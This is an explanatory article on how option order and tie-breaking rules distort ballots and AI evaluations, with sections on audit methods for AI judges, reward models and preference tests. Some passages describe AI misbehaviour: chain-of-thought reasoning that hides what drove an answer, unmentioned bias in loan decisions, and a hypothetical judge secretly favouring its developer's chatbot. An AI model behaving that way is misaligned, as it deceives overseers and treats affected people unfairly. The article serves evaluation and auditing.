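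Random order splits such votes evenly among the candidates on average, which prevents a lasting bias. It cannot recover preferences that these voters never expressed, and their ballots add noise that could still change the winner of a close race.

### A fixed order in court

Many US states still set ballot order by a fixed rule. A Florida law of 1951 gives first place for every office to the party that won the last election for governor. By 2018, Republicans had held the governorship for 20 years, and Democratic voters and organisations sued. Their expert Jon Krosnick, one of the researchers behind the Bush estimate, testified that being listed first had given candidates in Florida an average advantage of about five points. An expert for the other side disputed his method. Florida had never drawn its ballot order by lot, so the estimate had to separate the effect of being listed first from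 that of belonging to the party that had just won.

The trial court accepted the five-point figure, noted that some Florida elections had closer margins than that, and struck the law down. It said the state could rotate the names, draw lots or even use alphabetical order. (California's highest court had rejected alphabetical order in 1975, because it gave the advantage to the same surnames each time.)

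The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit then threw the case out in *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State* (2020). The judges held that voters suffer no legal injury merely because their candidate loses, and that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong official, since county supervisors arrange the ballots. They added that courts have no workable standard for a "fair" allocation of first place. The ruling left the choice of rule to the legislature, whose members run for office under it, and did not settle whether being listed first wins votes.

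### The same ballot for people and models

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a ballot that people had already used. In the original experiment, 180 students chose among 24 projects for Zurich, such as better cycle routes. The researchers gave the same list to 180 simulated voters run on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 on LLaMA-2, an older open model from Meta, and asked each to pick five. They then repeated the vote with the list reversed, and again with only the projects' ID numbers reversed.

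Reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that its Kendall correlation with the original ranking was −0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing the identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects towards the top. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list. The simulated voters gave convincing reasons for their choices, and the researchers could see the shift only when they added up the votes.

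The students all saw the projects in the same order, so Yang and colleagues could not measure how order affected them or show that models are more sensitive to order than people. Both models are also several generations old.

The wider ballot evidence suggests that order effects in AI should be largest where the chooser has little basis for a decision. The shopping agents fit this pattern, since a clear instruction about price reduced the effect of position. The Bush estimate also illustrates a risk in testing models. Rotating the options in a regular cycle can produce a false order effect if the cycle happens to line up with some feature of the test cases.

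The size and direction of ballot order effects do not carry over to AI models. The first name on a printed ballot usually gains votes, while models may favour any position or show almost no preference. In Rozado's hiring experiment, moving a CV from second place to first raised its chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, far more than first place adds to a candidate's vote in most elections, though the CVs were closely matched.

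The usual explanation for human order effects may not apply either, because a model given a complete list processes all of it before choosing.

Voters also differ from one another more than copies of a model do. Many people in an election already know whom they support and would vote the same way in any ballot order, which limits the effect on the total. All 180 simulated voters in each group ran on the same model, so they were likely to share its bias. Adding more copies would make the result look more certain without reducing that bias, but giving different copies the list in different orders would help spread the bias across the projects.

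## What goes wrong when an alignment evaluation ignores ties?

Researchers who ignore ties in an alignment evaluation can mistake a model's tie-breaking default for one of its values, or a real preference for indifference. Alignment evaluations test whether a model's values and behaviour match what its developers intended, and many of them depend on close choices. Researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, read the reasons it gives, or use its verdicts to train other models.

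Even research on option bias can contain a tie-breaking rule. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how models favour certain options in multiple-choice tests. One of its methods picks the option letter with the highest probability and breaks ties by letter index. If this rule picks the earlier letter, every exact tie counts as a slight preference for early letters. Exact ties are probably too rare to change the results much, but close choices are common in tests of a model's values.

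### Values from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so a model could not report a tie. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes, asked again and pooled the answers.

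They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. The utility of outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next, with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability and gives 50% when the means are equal. These utilities described the choices of large models better than those of small ones. Large models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

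Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion depends partly on how they interpret order effects. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. They infer that always answering A indicates indifference when the model has to pick one option. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

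A constant lean towards A would produce the same improvement. If the content contributes *q* to the gap and the lean contributes *b*, the gap is *q* + *b* in one order and *q* − *b* in the other, so averaging the two orders largely cancels the lean whether or not *q* is zero. The better predictions are therefore not enough to tell indifference from a fragile preference.

The two explanations predict different answers at nearby sums of money. If the model is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should prefer the money at $4,000. A lean toward A could make it answer A in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000. Indifference could not plausibly explain that result, because a model indifferent between the car and each sum would also have to be indifferent between $2,500 and $4,000.

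Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models grow, and they interpret this growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are forming. But small models may already have had some of these preferences, hidden by a stronger lean toward one position. Cycles also become rarer in larger models, though this doesn't show which explanation is right, because order effects can create cycles too. If order decides all three comparisons among three outcomes, each comparison averages 50% across the two orders, and choices drawn at random from those averages form a cycle a quarter of the time.

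### How a slight preference becomes ten lives for one

The paper's most striking result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers did not get this figure by asking the model directly. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *c*,

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is

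*N*₁ / *N*₂ = exp((*c*₂ − *c*₁) / *a*).

The exponential can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.1, the constants differ by 0.23, and the two variances add to 1. The exchange rate is then about ten to one, yet the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when equal numbers of lives are at stake. These values are invented, and GPT-4o's real preference may be stronger. But a reader who sees only the exchange rate cannot tell a strong preference from a weak one that barely changes with the number of lives.

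Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated or reworded the questions, added typing errors or changed the option labels. But every version still forced the model to choose, so these checks could not show what it would do if it could decline.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries, much as in the original study.

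Order alone cannot explain that ranking. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a pure position bias would have cancelled out and given the countries equal scores. The ranking could reflect a weak preference that appears only under a forced choice. Some of it could also be noise, since each country's score averages only 60 answers (ten opponents, two orders and three trials).

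The unanimous "no preference" does not prove neutrality either. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright, and training could easily have taught GPT-4o to give that answer. A system that has to allocate scarce aid cannot answer "no preference", so its users would get whatever the forced choice produces. The four-point result may be more relevant to them, but they would also need to know how small a difference in need would reverse it. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the exchange-rate calculation, so their experiment does not test the ten-to-one figure.

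Their other experiments show that a model's apparent values can depend on the layout of a survey. They gave five models 180 opinion questions with four possible answers, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average response often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people answered the same questions. The order or format of the answers could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model has the outlook of one country rather than another.

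The reply format can also matter. The forum post *do llms have stable preferences* reports that models rated tasks differently in free-form and structured answers.

### How a developer handles order

AI companies now run similar tests on their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the model was tested before release, describes one in which the model chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks. Anthropic ranked the tasks by their results over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records. Later rounds therefore contain many close comparisons, where the order of the two tasks is most likely to matter. The card's account of this test covers changes in wording but not the order of the tasks. If the order was random, a lean towards the first or second task would mostly add noise, but if it followed a task list, the lean could favour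 whole categories of tasks.

The card gives more detail about a second test, in which the model chose between a change to its own circumstances and an outcome in which it was helpful or prevented harm. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, and measured how often an answer differed from the model's majority answer. This flip rate was 8% for Claude Mythos Preview and below 24% for every model tested.

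The average flip rate of 8% limits how many questions order alone could have decided. If order alone decided a question, and each order came up 15 times, the answers would split evenly and the flip rate would be 50%. At most 16% of the questions can therefore be of this kind, and fewer if changes in wording caused some of the flips. Few reports of forced-choice results give enough information to calculate this limit.

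A model's answers can stay the same when the order of the options changes and still depend on how the question is framed. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred a change to its own circumstances over a minor helpful act 47% of the time when the question was neutral, and 80% of the time when the prompt was attributed to Anthropic's model welfare team.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports similar forced choices but does not describe the order of the options. It also uses the model's stated reasons as evidence. When Mythos 5 chose a change to its own circumstances, 73% of its responses argued that the change would benefit users. When Anthropic removed every response containing this argument, the rate at which the model chose such changes over helpfulness fell by 14 percentage points.

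The rate could fall even if the argument had no influence on the model's choice. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses choose the change, 30 of those 40 mention users, and none of the other 60 do. Removing those 30 leaves 10 out of 70, so the rate drops from 40% to 14%, even if the model always settled on its choice before writing the argument. Unless the stated reason was the real one, the drop doesn't show that the model wants these changes mainly for its users' sake.

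### Reasons that leave out the order

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, often leaves out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues led models towards answer A by giving them worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their answers. Similarly, the AI judge that favoured whichever answer came first called it "more detailed" and didn't mention the order.

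Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found the same thing without planting a pattern. They wrote 4,834 pairs of factual questions, such as whether one place is south of another. The second question in each pair reversed the first, so exactly one has the answer yes. They asked 15 models each question ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that the comparison makes little sense for places on different continents. Answering no to both questions implies that whichever place is named second is further south. A lean towards "no" therefore acts like a position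 bias, even though the model's reasoning never mentioned the order of the names.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as affected only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this strict measure, 13.49% of pairs were affected for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

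The wording of a question might instead change which facts a model recalls. That could explain many cases, but for the median model, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18% of affected pairs. The researchers could also partly predict a model's lean from its internal activity before it began to reason.

Low rates of unfaithful reasoning on factual questions are only limited evidence that a model reasons faithfully in close judgments. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when a model's initial belief about the answer was weak, and in a close call that belief is weak almost by definition. Unfaithful reasoning is also harder to detect in close calls. Gemini was exposed by a contradiction, since two places cannot each be south of the other, but a judge can prefer one essay for its brevity and another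 for its thoroughness without saying anything false.

### A pattern that no single case reveals

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned biases in decisions of this kind. Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. The researchers used other language models to suggest traits that might matter and to write two versions of each application that differed in one trait. They reported a bias if the trait changed decisions more often in one direction than the other and the model cited the trait in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

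One of the traits was the applicant's religion, mentioned in a sentence of the loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of an application, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Either decision would look reasonable in a loan file. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those mentioning a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those mentioning a majority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

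A bias of this size takes many cases to detect. The published p-value, about one in a million, implies that an auditor would need roughly 400 pairs of applications to reach the usual 5% threshold, even if the auditor already suspected that religion affected the decisions and could submit each application twice. A loan officer who reads the explanations one at a time has almost no chance of noticing the bias.

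The study varied the traits of applicants, not the order of options, so it does not show how often order goes unmentioned. Its method detected 85% of the biases that the researchers secretly instructed a model to have, but it could find only biases involving traits that another model had suggested.

A hidden loyalty could be just as hard to spot. Suppose an AI judge compares its developer's chatbot with an equally good rival 10,000 times and adds a small bonus to the developer's answers. With the figures used earlier for a first-place bonus (*D* = 10 and *d* = 1), the developer's chatbot wins 5,500 comparisons instead of 5,000. A reviewer could defend nearly all of the 500 changed verdicts, because the winning answers in those are worse by only 0.5 on average.

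Now suppose that the judge has no loyalty but favours whichever answer comes first, and that a script always lists the developer's chatbot first. Its verdicts would be exactly the same as a loyal judge's, so nobody could tell the two judges apart by reading the verdicts unless the order varied. The difference matters because loyalty should worry the judge's developer, whereas shuffling the list would neutralise a default to the first answer.

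Averaging over both orders distinguishes these two judges. But, as with the shopping agents, a strong bias towards one position can produce an even split that hides a preference. A model that slightly favours its developer could then pass as neutral, and act on that preference in settings where the position bias is weaker.

### From a judge's lean to a trained model

AI judges also supply training data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge picks the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the judge would. The developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the inherent weaknesses of this kind of feedback.

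*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) measured the lean in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, which labelled pairs of summaries in both orders.

| Labelling model | Same place preferred in both orders | Place it usually preferred in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second (99%) |

The effect on training depends on how the developer orders the answers. If a script always puts answers from one source second, and the labels unaffected by order split evenly, PaLM 2 XS would prefer that source in about 77% of pairs and PaLM 2 L in about 42%. The reward model would learn to favour or penalise whatever distinguishes that source's answers, such as tone or length.

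If the order is random, the bias becomes noise instead. With PaLM 2 XS, 56% of the labels would in effect be coin tosses, so only 72% of all labels would be right even if the remaining 44% were all correct. The reward model would learn less from each label but would not learn to favour either source.

A chatbot cannot learn to exploit a judge's position bias the way it can exploit a preference for long answers, because it controls the length of its answer but not where a script places it. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warns that labels favouring length can produce chatbots that write too much. Position bias can affect what a chatbot writes only if position correlates with some feature of the text.

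A fixed order can still weaken the training signal. Suppose a developer rewards a new answer whenever it beats a reference answer of quality 5, and the judge adds 0.3 to whichever answer comes second. If the new answer always comes second, answers of quality 4.8 and 5.1 both win and get the same reward, so training does not favor the better one. Without the added 0.3, only the answer of quality 5.1 would win.

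Some reward models compare two answers directly and so have a position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several by changing the order of the answers. On one set of pairs, a model called RRM-7B had an accuracy of 75.8% or 29.6%, depending on the order. If those are the results for the two opposite orders, they average 52.7%, barely better than chance, and a developer who tested only the favourable order would have thought the model fairly good. The paper's own reward model, which was trained with the order randomised, was much more stable.

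The order of the scores in a judge's rubric can also affect training. Xu and colleagues point out that changing this order would mean training a reward model on a different winner for roughly a quarter of prompts.

Further training can reduce a reward model's average preference for one position instead of amplifying it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a reward model that compares two texts and at first favoured the second. As reinforcement learning continued, the share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50%. That share still varied from batch to batch, though an extra weighting against position bias reduced the variation. The average also doesn't show how many individual verdicts depended on the order of the texts.

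These results concern labels and reward models. Direct evidence is lacking on whether a chatbot trained on order-biased labels develops an order bias itself. The risk is probably greatest when developers train a new judge on an old judge's verdicts, because the new judge sees both answers and their order, and can learn the old judge's order bias as if it were part of the task.

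## How can an evaluator detect a hidden tie-breaking rule?

An evaluator can find most hidden tie-breaking rules by changing the order of the rows in a file, then the order of the options in a prompt, then the options' letters, one at a time. Testing the program before the model makes sense because those tests take almost no effort and a faulty sort can make an unbiased model look biased.

### Reading the code and counting the ties

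The evaluator should begin by searching the code for every maximum, sort and top-K function and checking how each handles equal scores. Some rules are harder to spot. A loop that replaces its current best option only when a new score is higher keeps the first of several equal options, while a loop that also replaces it when the scores are equal keeps the last. A script that records "A" whenever it can't parse a judge's reply also contains a tie-breaking rule.

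Tie-breaking rules can hide in steps meant to reduce bias. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts. The model saw each set in three orders, and one of Seo's methods took a majority vote across them. Ties went to the image whose identifier came first, which usually came from the same image generator. A judge that always picked the first image shown would choose a different image in each order, and the tie-breaking rule would then usually select that generator's image.

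The evaluator should next log how often ties occur, using the scores before they are rounded for display. If the system returns one option, the evaluator should count how often two or more options share the top score. If it returns a shortlist, the evaluator should count how often tied options fall on both sides of the cutoff.

### Shuffling the rows while the scores stay fixed

An audit by Guo and colleagues found that list order had inflated recommender scores. They call an evaluation program row-order invariant if shuffling its input rows doesn't change the final ranking. To test this, the evaluator saves each option's identity, score and correct label, shuffles the rows, and reruns the ranking step. The rerun doesn't use the model, so any change in the ranking must come from the program.

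The whole list needs shuffling, because moving only the correct option to a random place can leave it with an advantage. Suppose the correct option ties with two of the 30 other options, which are both at the end of the file. If only the correct option is moved at random, it will land ahead of both in 29 of 31 cases, whereas a fair rule would put it first in a third of them.

A program can pass a test that shuffles the order of the applicants and still have an unfair tie-breaking rule. For example, if it sorts tied applicants by surname, shuffling the file won't change the ranking, because each surname moves with its applicant. To catch such rules, the evaluator can keep the scores fixed, swap the tied applicants' names or identifiers, and check whether the winner changes, which would show that the name or identifier was breaking the tie.

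Guo and colleagues recommend breaking ties by a hash of the user's and item's identifiers, which also passes the shuffle test. Their original program shortened the hashes to 32-bit numbers, and in one of 30,000 tests two different products had the same hash. This didn't affect the results, but they now use the full hash and break any remaining ties by the item's identifier.

They suggest that every evaluation with many ties report six things:

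1. How the evaluator chose the candidates, how many there were, and whether any could appear twice.
2. Whether the correct option had a fixed place before sorting, and whether the program shuffled each list.
3. How often any options tied, how often the correct one was in a tie, and how often a tie crossed the cutoff.
4. The tie-breaking rule, including any random seed and what happens if two hashes match.
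5. Whether the ranking, or its average over tie orders, survived the shuffle test.
6. The result under a different tie-breaking rule, or averaged over every order that the ties allow.

### Showing the model two identical options

Once the program has passed, the evaluator can test the model by showing it the same option twice. Since both copies have the same content, any consistent preference for one comes from its position or label.

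The prompt should force a choice. If it allows ties, a model can notice that the options match and declare a tie, so the evaluator learns little about what the model does with two options that are merely close. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked near-identical applications equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

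In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. For every judge, the shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most 0.04, which Soumik calls negligible bias. The same judges also compared real answers in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever a judge's two verdicts disagreed. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 32.8% of cases, but a more detailed prompt cut this to 12.5%. The judge probably declared some of those ties itself, but the drop suggests that many came from an order effect that the test with identical answers had not revealed.

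An evaluator can also test a model on options that differ but have no meaning. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words and marked one of four options as correct at random. A model should score about 25%, but some scored above 95% when the researchers moved the correct answers to one letter. The researchers had made the same change in the prompt's five worked examples, and the models copied the pattern, sometimes openly in their reasoning. An evaluator who finds a strong lean towards one letter should therefore check the examples in the prompt before attributing the lean to the model.

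### Swapping the order of real pairs

Identical options reveal a lean, but not how often it decides real comparisons. For that the evaluator needs an order swap on pairs from actual use. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie:

| Result over both orders | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer won both times | 120 | 120 |
| First place won both times | 64 | 40 |
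| Second place won both times | 16 | 40 |
| Share of all verdicts won by first place | 62% | 50% |
| Share of pairs in which the verdict followed the order | 40% | 40% |

Each consistent pair gives one win to first place and one to second. For judge 1, first place therefore has 120 wins from the consistent pairs and 128 from the 64 pairs it won twice, or 248 of 400. For judge 2, it has 120 wins from the consistent pairs and 80 from the 40 pairs it won twice, or exactly half. An evaluator who checked only first place's share of wins would find no bias in judge 2, even though its winner changed with the order as often as judge 1's did.

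*One Bias Score, Two Factors* proves that this holds for lists of any length. The paper measures how unevenly a model's answers fall across the places, when every option has appeared equally often in each, and shows that this unevenness is exactly

flip rate × unevenness among the questions that flip.

If each option appears equally often in each position, a question whose answer never changes adds equally to every position's total. Only questions whose answers change with the order can make the totals uneven. A model that changes its answers often but only mildly favors one position can therefore have the same overall score as a model that rarely changes its answers but strongly favors one position when it does.

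Swap results from real judges vary widely. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. Their verdicts were inconsistent after the answers were swapped in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most consistent judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. In the 27 sets of results that recorded the order of the descriptions, that order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%.

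### Separating order from chance

The table for judge 2 could also describe a judge that has a firm preference in 40 pairs and, ignoring order, tosses a coin each time for the other 160. In half of those 160 pairs, the same answer wins both times. In a quarter, the answer shown first wins both times, and in the remaining quarter, the answer shown second does. Adding the 40 firm preferences gives 120, 40 and 40, the same results as a judge whose every flip comes from order.

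An evaluator can tell the two apart by repeating each comparison *in the same order*. The coin-tossing judge would change its verdict in about 80 of the 200 pairs, while a judge that only followed order would change none.

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by having ten models rate 200 film-review sentences from 1 to 5. They ran one prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7, then ran a version with the scale reversed, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings when the prompt was repeated and 10% when the scale was reversed. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 13% and 14.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 200 sentences. Reversal had a detectable effect beyond chance in six of the ten models.

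Evaluators also need to compare reordering with plain repetition when they test newer models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers to knowledge questions when the researchers repeated the same order, and 1.6% when they changed it. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%. Both comparisons used two calls per question. Luna's flip rate over four orders was 34.2%, but comparing that figure with a single repeat would exaggerate the effect of order, because an answer has more chances to change over four calls than over two.

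### How many comparisons are enough?

To tell a first-place share of 55% from 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, an evaluator needs

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

independent comparisons. The number rises steeply as the lean shrinks: 194 are enough for a share of 60%, but 52% takes about 4,900.

Judging each pair in both orders requires fewer pairs, because when the same item wins both times, each position gets exactly one win and the pair adds no noise. About 310 pairs can detect the same 55% win rate if order decides 40% of them, and about 155 can if it decides 20%.

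Asking about one pair 783 times will not do. The calls share the same two answers, so they mostly repeat whatever the judge makes of that pair. If the results of two calls on the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then *N* calls, with *m* on each pair, are worth only about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 16 pairs, 50 calls on each and a correlation of 0.5, 800 calls are worth about 31.

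Yagubyan correctly tested for position bias on 29 majority verdicts, one per question, instead of the 1,450 calls that produced them. But with so few questions, about 19 in 20 such studies would fail to detect a judge whose majority verdict favoured the first answer 55% of the time.

Counting calls as independent can also create a false finding. Żatuchin tested whether models favour text they wrote themselves. Treating all 21,828 choices as independent made the preference look highly significant. But the variance between combinations of writer and judge was about four times what independent choices would have produced, and Żatuchin's test on the combinations found no clear preference (p = 0.14).

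### Telling a place from a letter

An ordinary order swap can't separate a lean towards the first place from one towards the letter A. That takes four prompts for each pair of options, *x* and *y*:

| Prompt | Model that always takes the first place | Model that always takes letter A | Model that prefers *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* as A, then *y* as B | *x* | *x* | *x* |
| *y* as A, then *x* as B | *y* | *y* | *x* |
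| *x* as B, then *y* as A | *x* | *y* | *x* |
| *y* as B, then *x* as A | *y* | *x* | *x* |

The first two rows show the ordinary swap. Moving only the right answer in a multiple-choice test has the same weakness, because each letter stays in the same position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but D was always last, so they may have been avoiding the last position rather than the letter.

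For long lists, an evaluator can number the options backwards to check whether a model favours low numbers or early positions. When *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) did this, models still favoured the candidates near the top, so low numbers could not have been the cause. Seo found that Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 49% of calls, against 28% expected by chance, and further tests ruled out the letter labels as the cause.

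Testing every combination of order and identifiers soon becomes impractical, because ten applicants can be listed in 3,628,800 orders and their identifiers can be assigned in as many ways. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives the best-matched applicant a fixed identifier, moves that applicant through each place in the list, and adds up the results to estimate the identifier's effect on the model's choice. Repeating this with other identifiers and comparing the results for each place gives an estimate of each place's effect.

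### Measuring how far the lean reaches

If a model picks the same position in both orders at a temperature of 0, the evaluator should repeat the question at a temperature of 1, which can expose a weak preference between the options that position bias had hidden. Repeated calls on one pair are useful here because the evaluator wants to know about that pair. Telling a 60% preference from an even split takes about 194 calls, half in each order. Even then, a very strong lean toward one position can hide the preference.

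To test whether a judge's bias toward the first option also overrides clear preferences, the evaluator can plot the first option's win rate against the difference in quality (first minus second). An unbiased judge's curve crosses 50% at zero. If the judge adds 1 point to the first option's quality, the curve crosses 50% at −1, because the extra point cancels the first option's disadvantage. If the curve stays above 50% however poor the first option is, the judge is doing more than breaking ties.

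The evaluator must measure quality independently of the judge's own verdicts, because flips pull those verdicts towards an even split. Roy and colleagues' résumés, which have one, two or three required qualifications removed, already provide such a measure.

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which always showed its judges the reference answer first, suggests swapping only the near-ties, where verdicts changed most often between runs. An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can find these from a single run. In a typical test in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, when a question whose answer changed with the order was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the narrower gap between its two most probable options about 85% of the time. The sample should still include some pairs with a clear winner, or it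 will miss a bias strong enough to reverse those verdicts.

### Does the favoured place go with a trait?

To see whether a lean harms a particular group, the evaluator can count in the logs how often each group or model came first. If first place wins both times in a share *f* of pairs, second place in a share *s*, and a group stands first in a share *p*, then two equally good groups split the wins so that this one gets

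1/2 + (*f* − *s*)(*p* − 1/2).

With judge 1's figures of 0.32 and 0.08, a group that appears first 80% of the time wins 57.2% of the time. The evaluator can test whether order is responsible by rerunning the logged comparisons with every pair reversed. If it is, the group's share of wins should fall to about 42.8%.

For judge 2, the formula gives no advantage, but it assumes the lean is the same in every kind of comparison. Suppose judge 2 favours the chatbot listed first in its 40 affected coding questions and the one listed second in its 40 affected writing questions. A chatbot that a script lists first for coding and second for writing would win all 80. An evaluator therefore needs to split the swap table by task and by group.

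In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began ordering them at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared users' choices before and after the change, and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when the old rule put it first. The effect varied with the number of answers on the page. An earlier study, which apparently pooled all the pages, had found no significant effect.

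A model's position bias can also depend on whose text it is judging. In Żatuchin's data, order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about products when Llama had written the model-written description, but 26% when another model had. This made Llama seem to dislike its own writing, but the difference almost disappeared among choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped. Across the four cases that allowed this comparison, order decided 42% of choices about a model's own text and 41% of the others, and Żatuchin concludes that position bias does not depend on whose text it is. Four cases are weak evidence for that, especially when Llama's differs so much.

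Before comparing groups, the evaluator should also check that each group had the same material. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that rewording a prompt disadvantaged Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point rating scale. But the groups in that part of the study had different applications, and when the researchers compared matching applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

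### Rules these tests would miss

Some tie-breaking rules don't depend on order. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain text and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it far more often than two human readers did. A judge with this preference picks the same winner in both orders, so the swap table would count the pair among the 120 consistent ones. To find the rule, an evaluator has to suspect formatting and then run a test that varies only the formatting.

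Rules that very rarely apply are also hard to find by experiment. If a rule for exact ties between letters raises A's share of verdicts only to 50.6%, detecting it would take nearly 60,000 independent comparisons, so reading the code is far quicker.

Reordering a finished list also can't reveal a rule applied before the list was made. A shopping agent that accepts the first offer to arrive may show no preference for any position in a list, so the evaluator would have to delay some offers to detect its rule. If a search tool returns only 10 of 12 tied products, the model never receives the other two, however the evaluator reorders the 10.

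## How can an evaluation stop order from deciding the result?

An evaluator can stop order from deciding most results by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and combining the two answers. One common way of combining them turns small but real differences into ties. Telling the judge to ignore order is the easiest alternative, but it hardly works.

| Remedy | Calls per comparison | Effect on order bias | Main drawback |
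|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, used once | 1 | Becomes noise | Single verdicts stay unreliable |
| Both orders, average the probabilities | 2 | Cancels | Preferences look weaker than they are |
| Both orders, tie if the verdicts disagree | 2 | Cancels | Small real differences become ties |
| Several random orders of a list | 3 to 5 | Mostly cancels | Cost |
| Instruction to ignore order | 1 | Almost none | False reassurance |
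| Estimate the lean and subtract it | 1, plus some swaps | Cancels if the lean is constant | Fails if the lean varies by task |
| Model in which order cannot matter | 1 | Disappears | Needs access to the model's internals |

### Combining two orders

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y in both orders, and the evaluator can see the probability it gives to each verdict. Here are four such pairs:

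| Chance of X when X is first | Chance of X when X is second | Tie if the verdicts disagree | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | X wins | 0.80, X wins |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | Tie | 0.60, X wins |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Tie | 0.50, tie |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | Tie | 0.49, Y wins |

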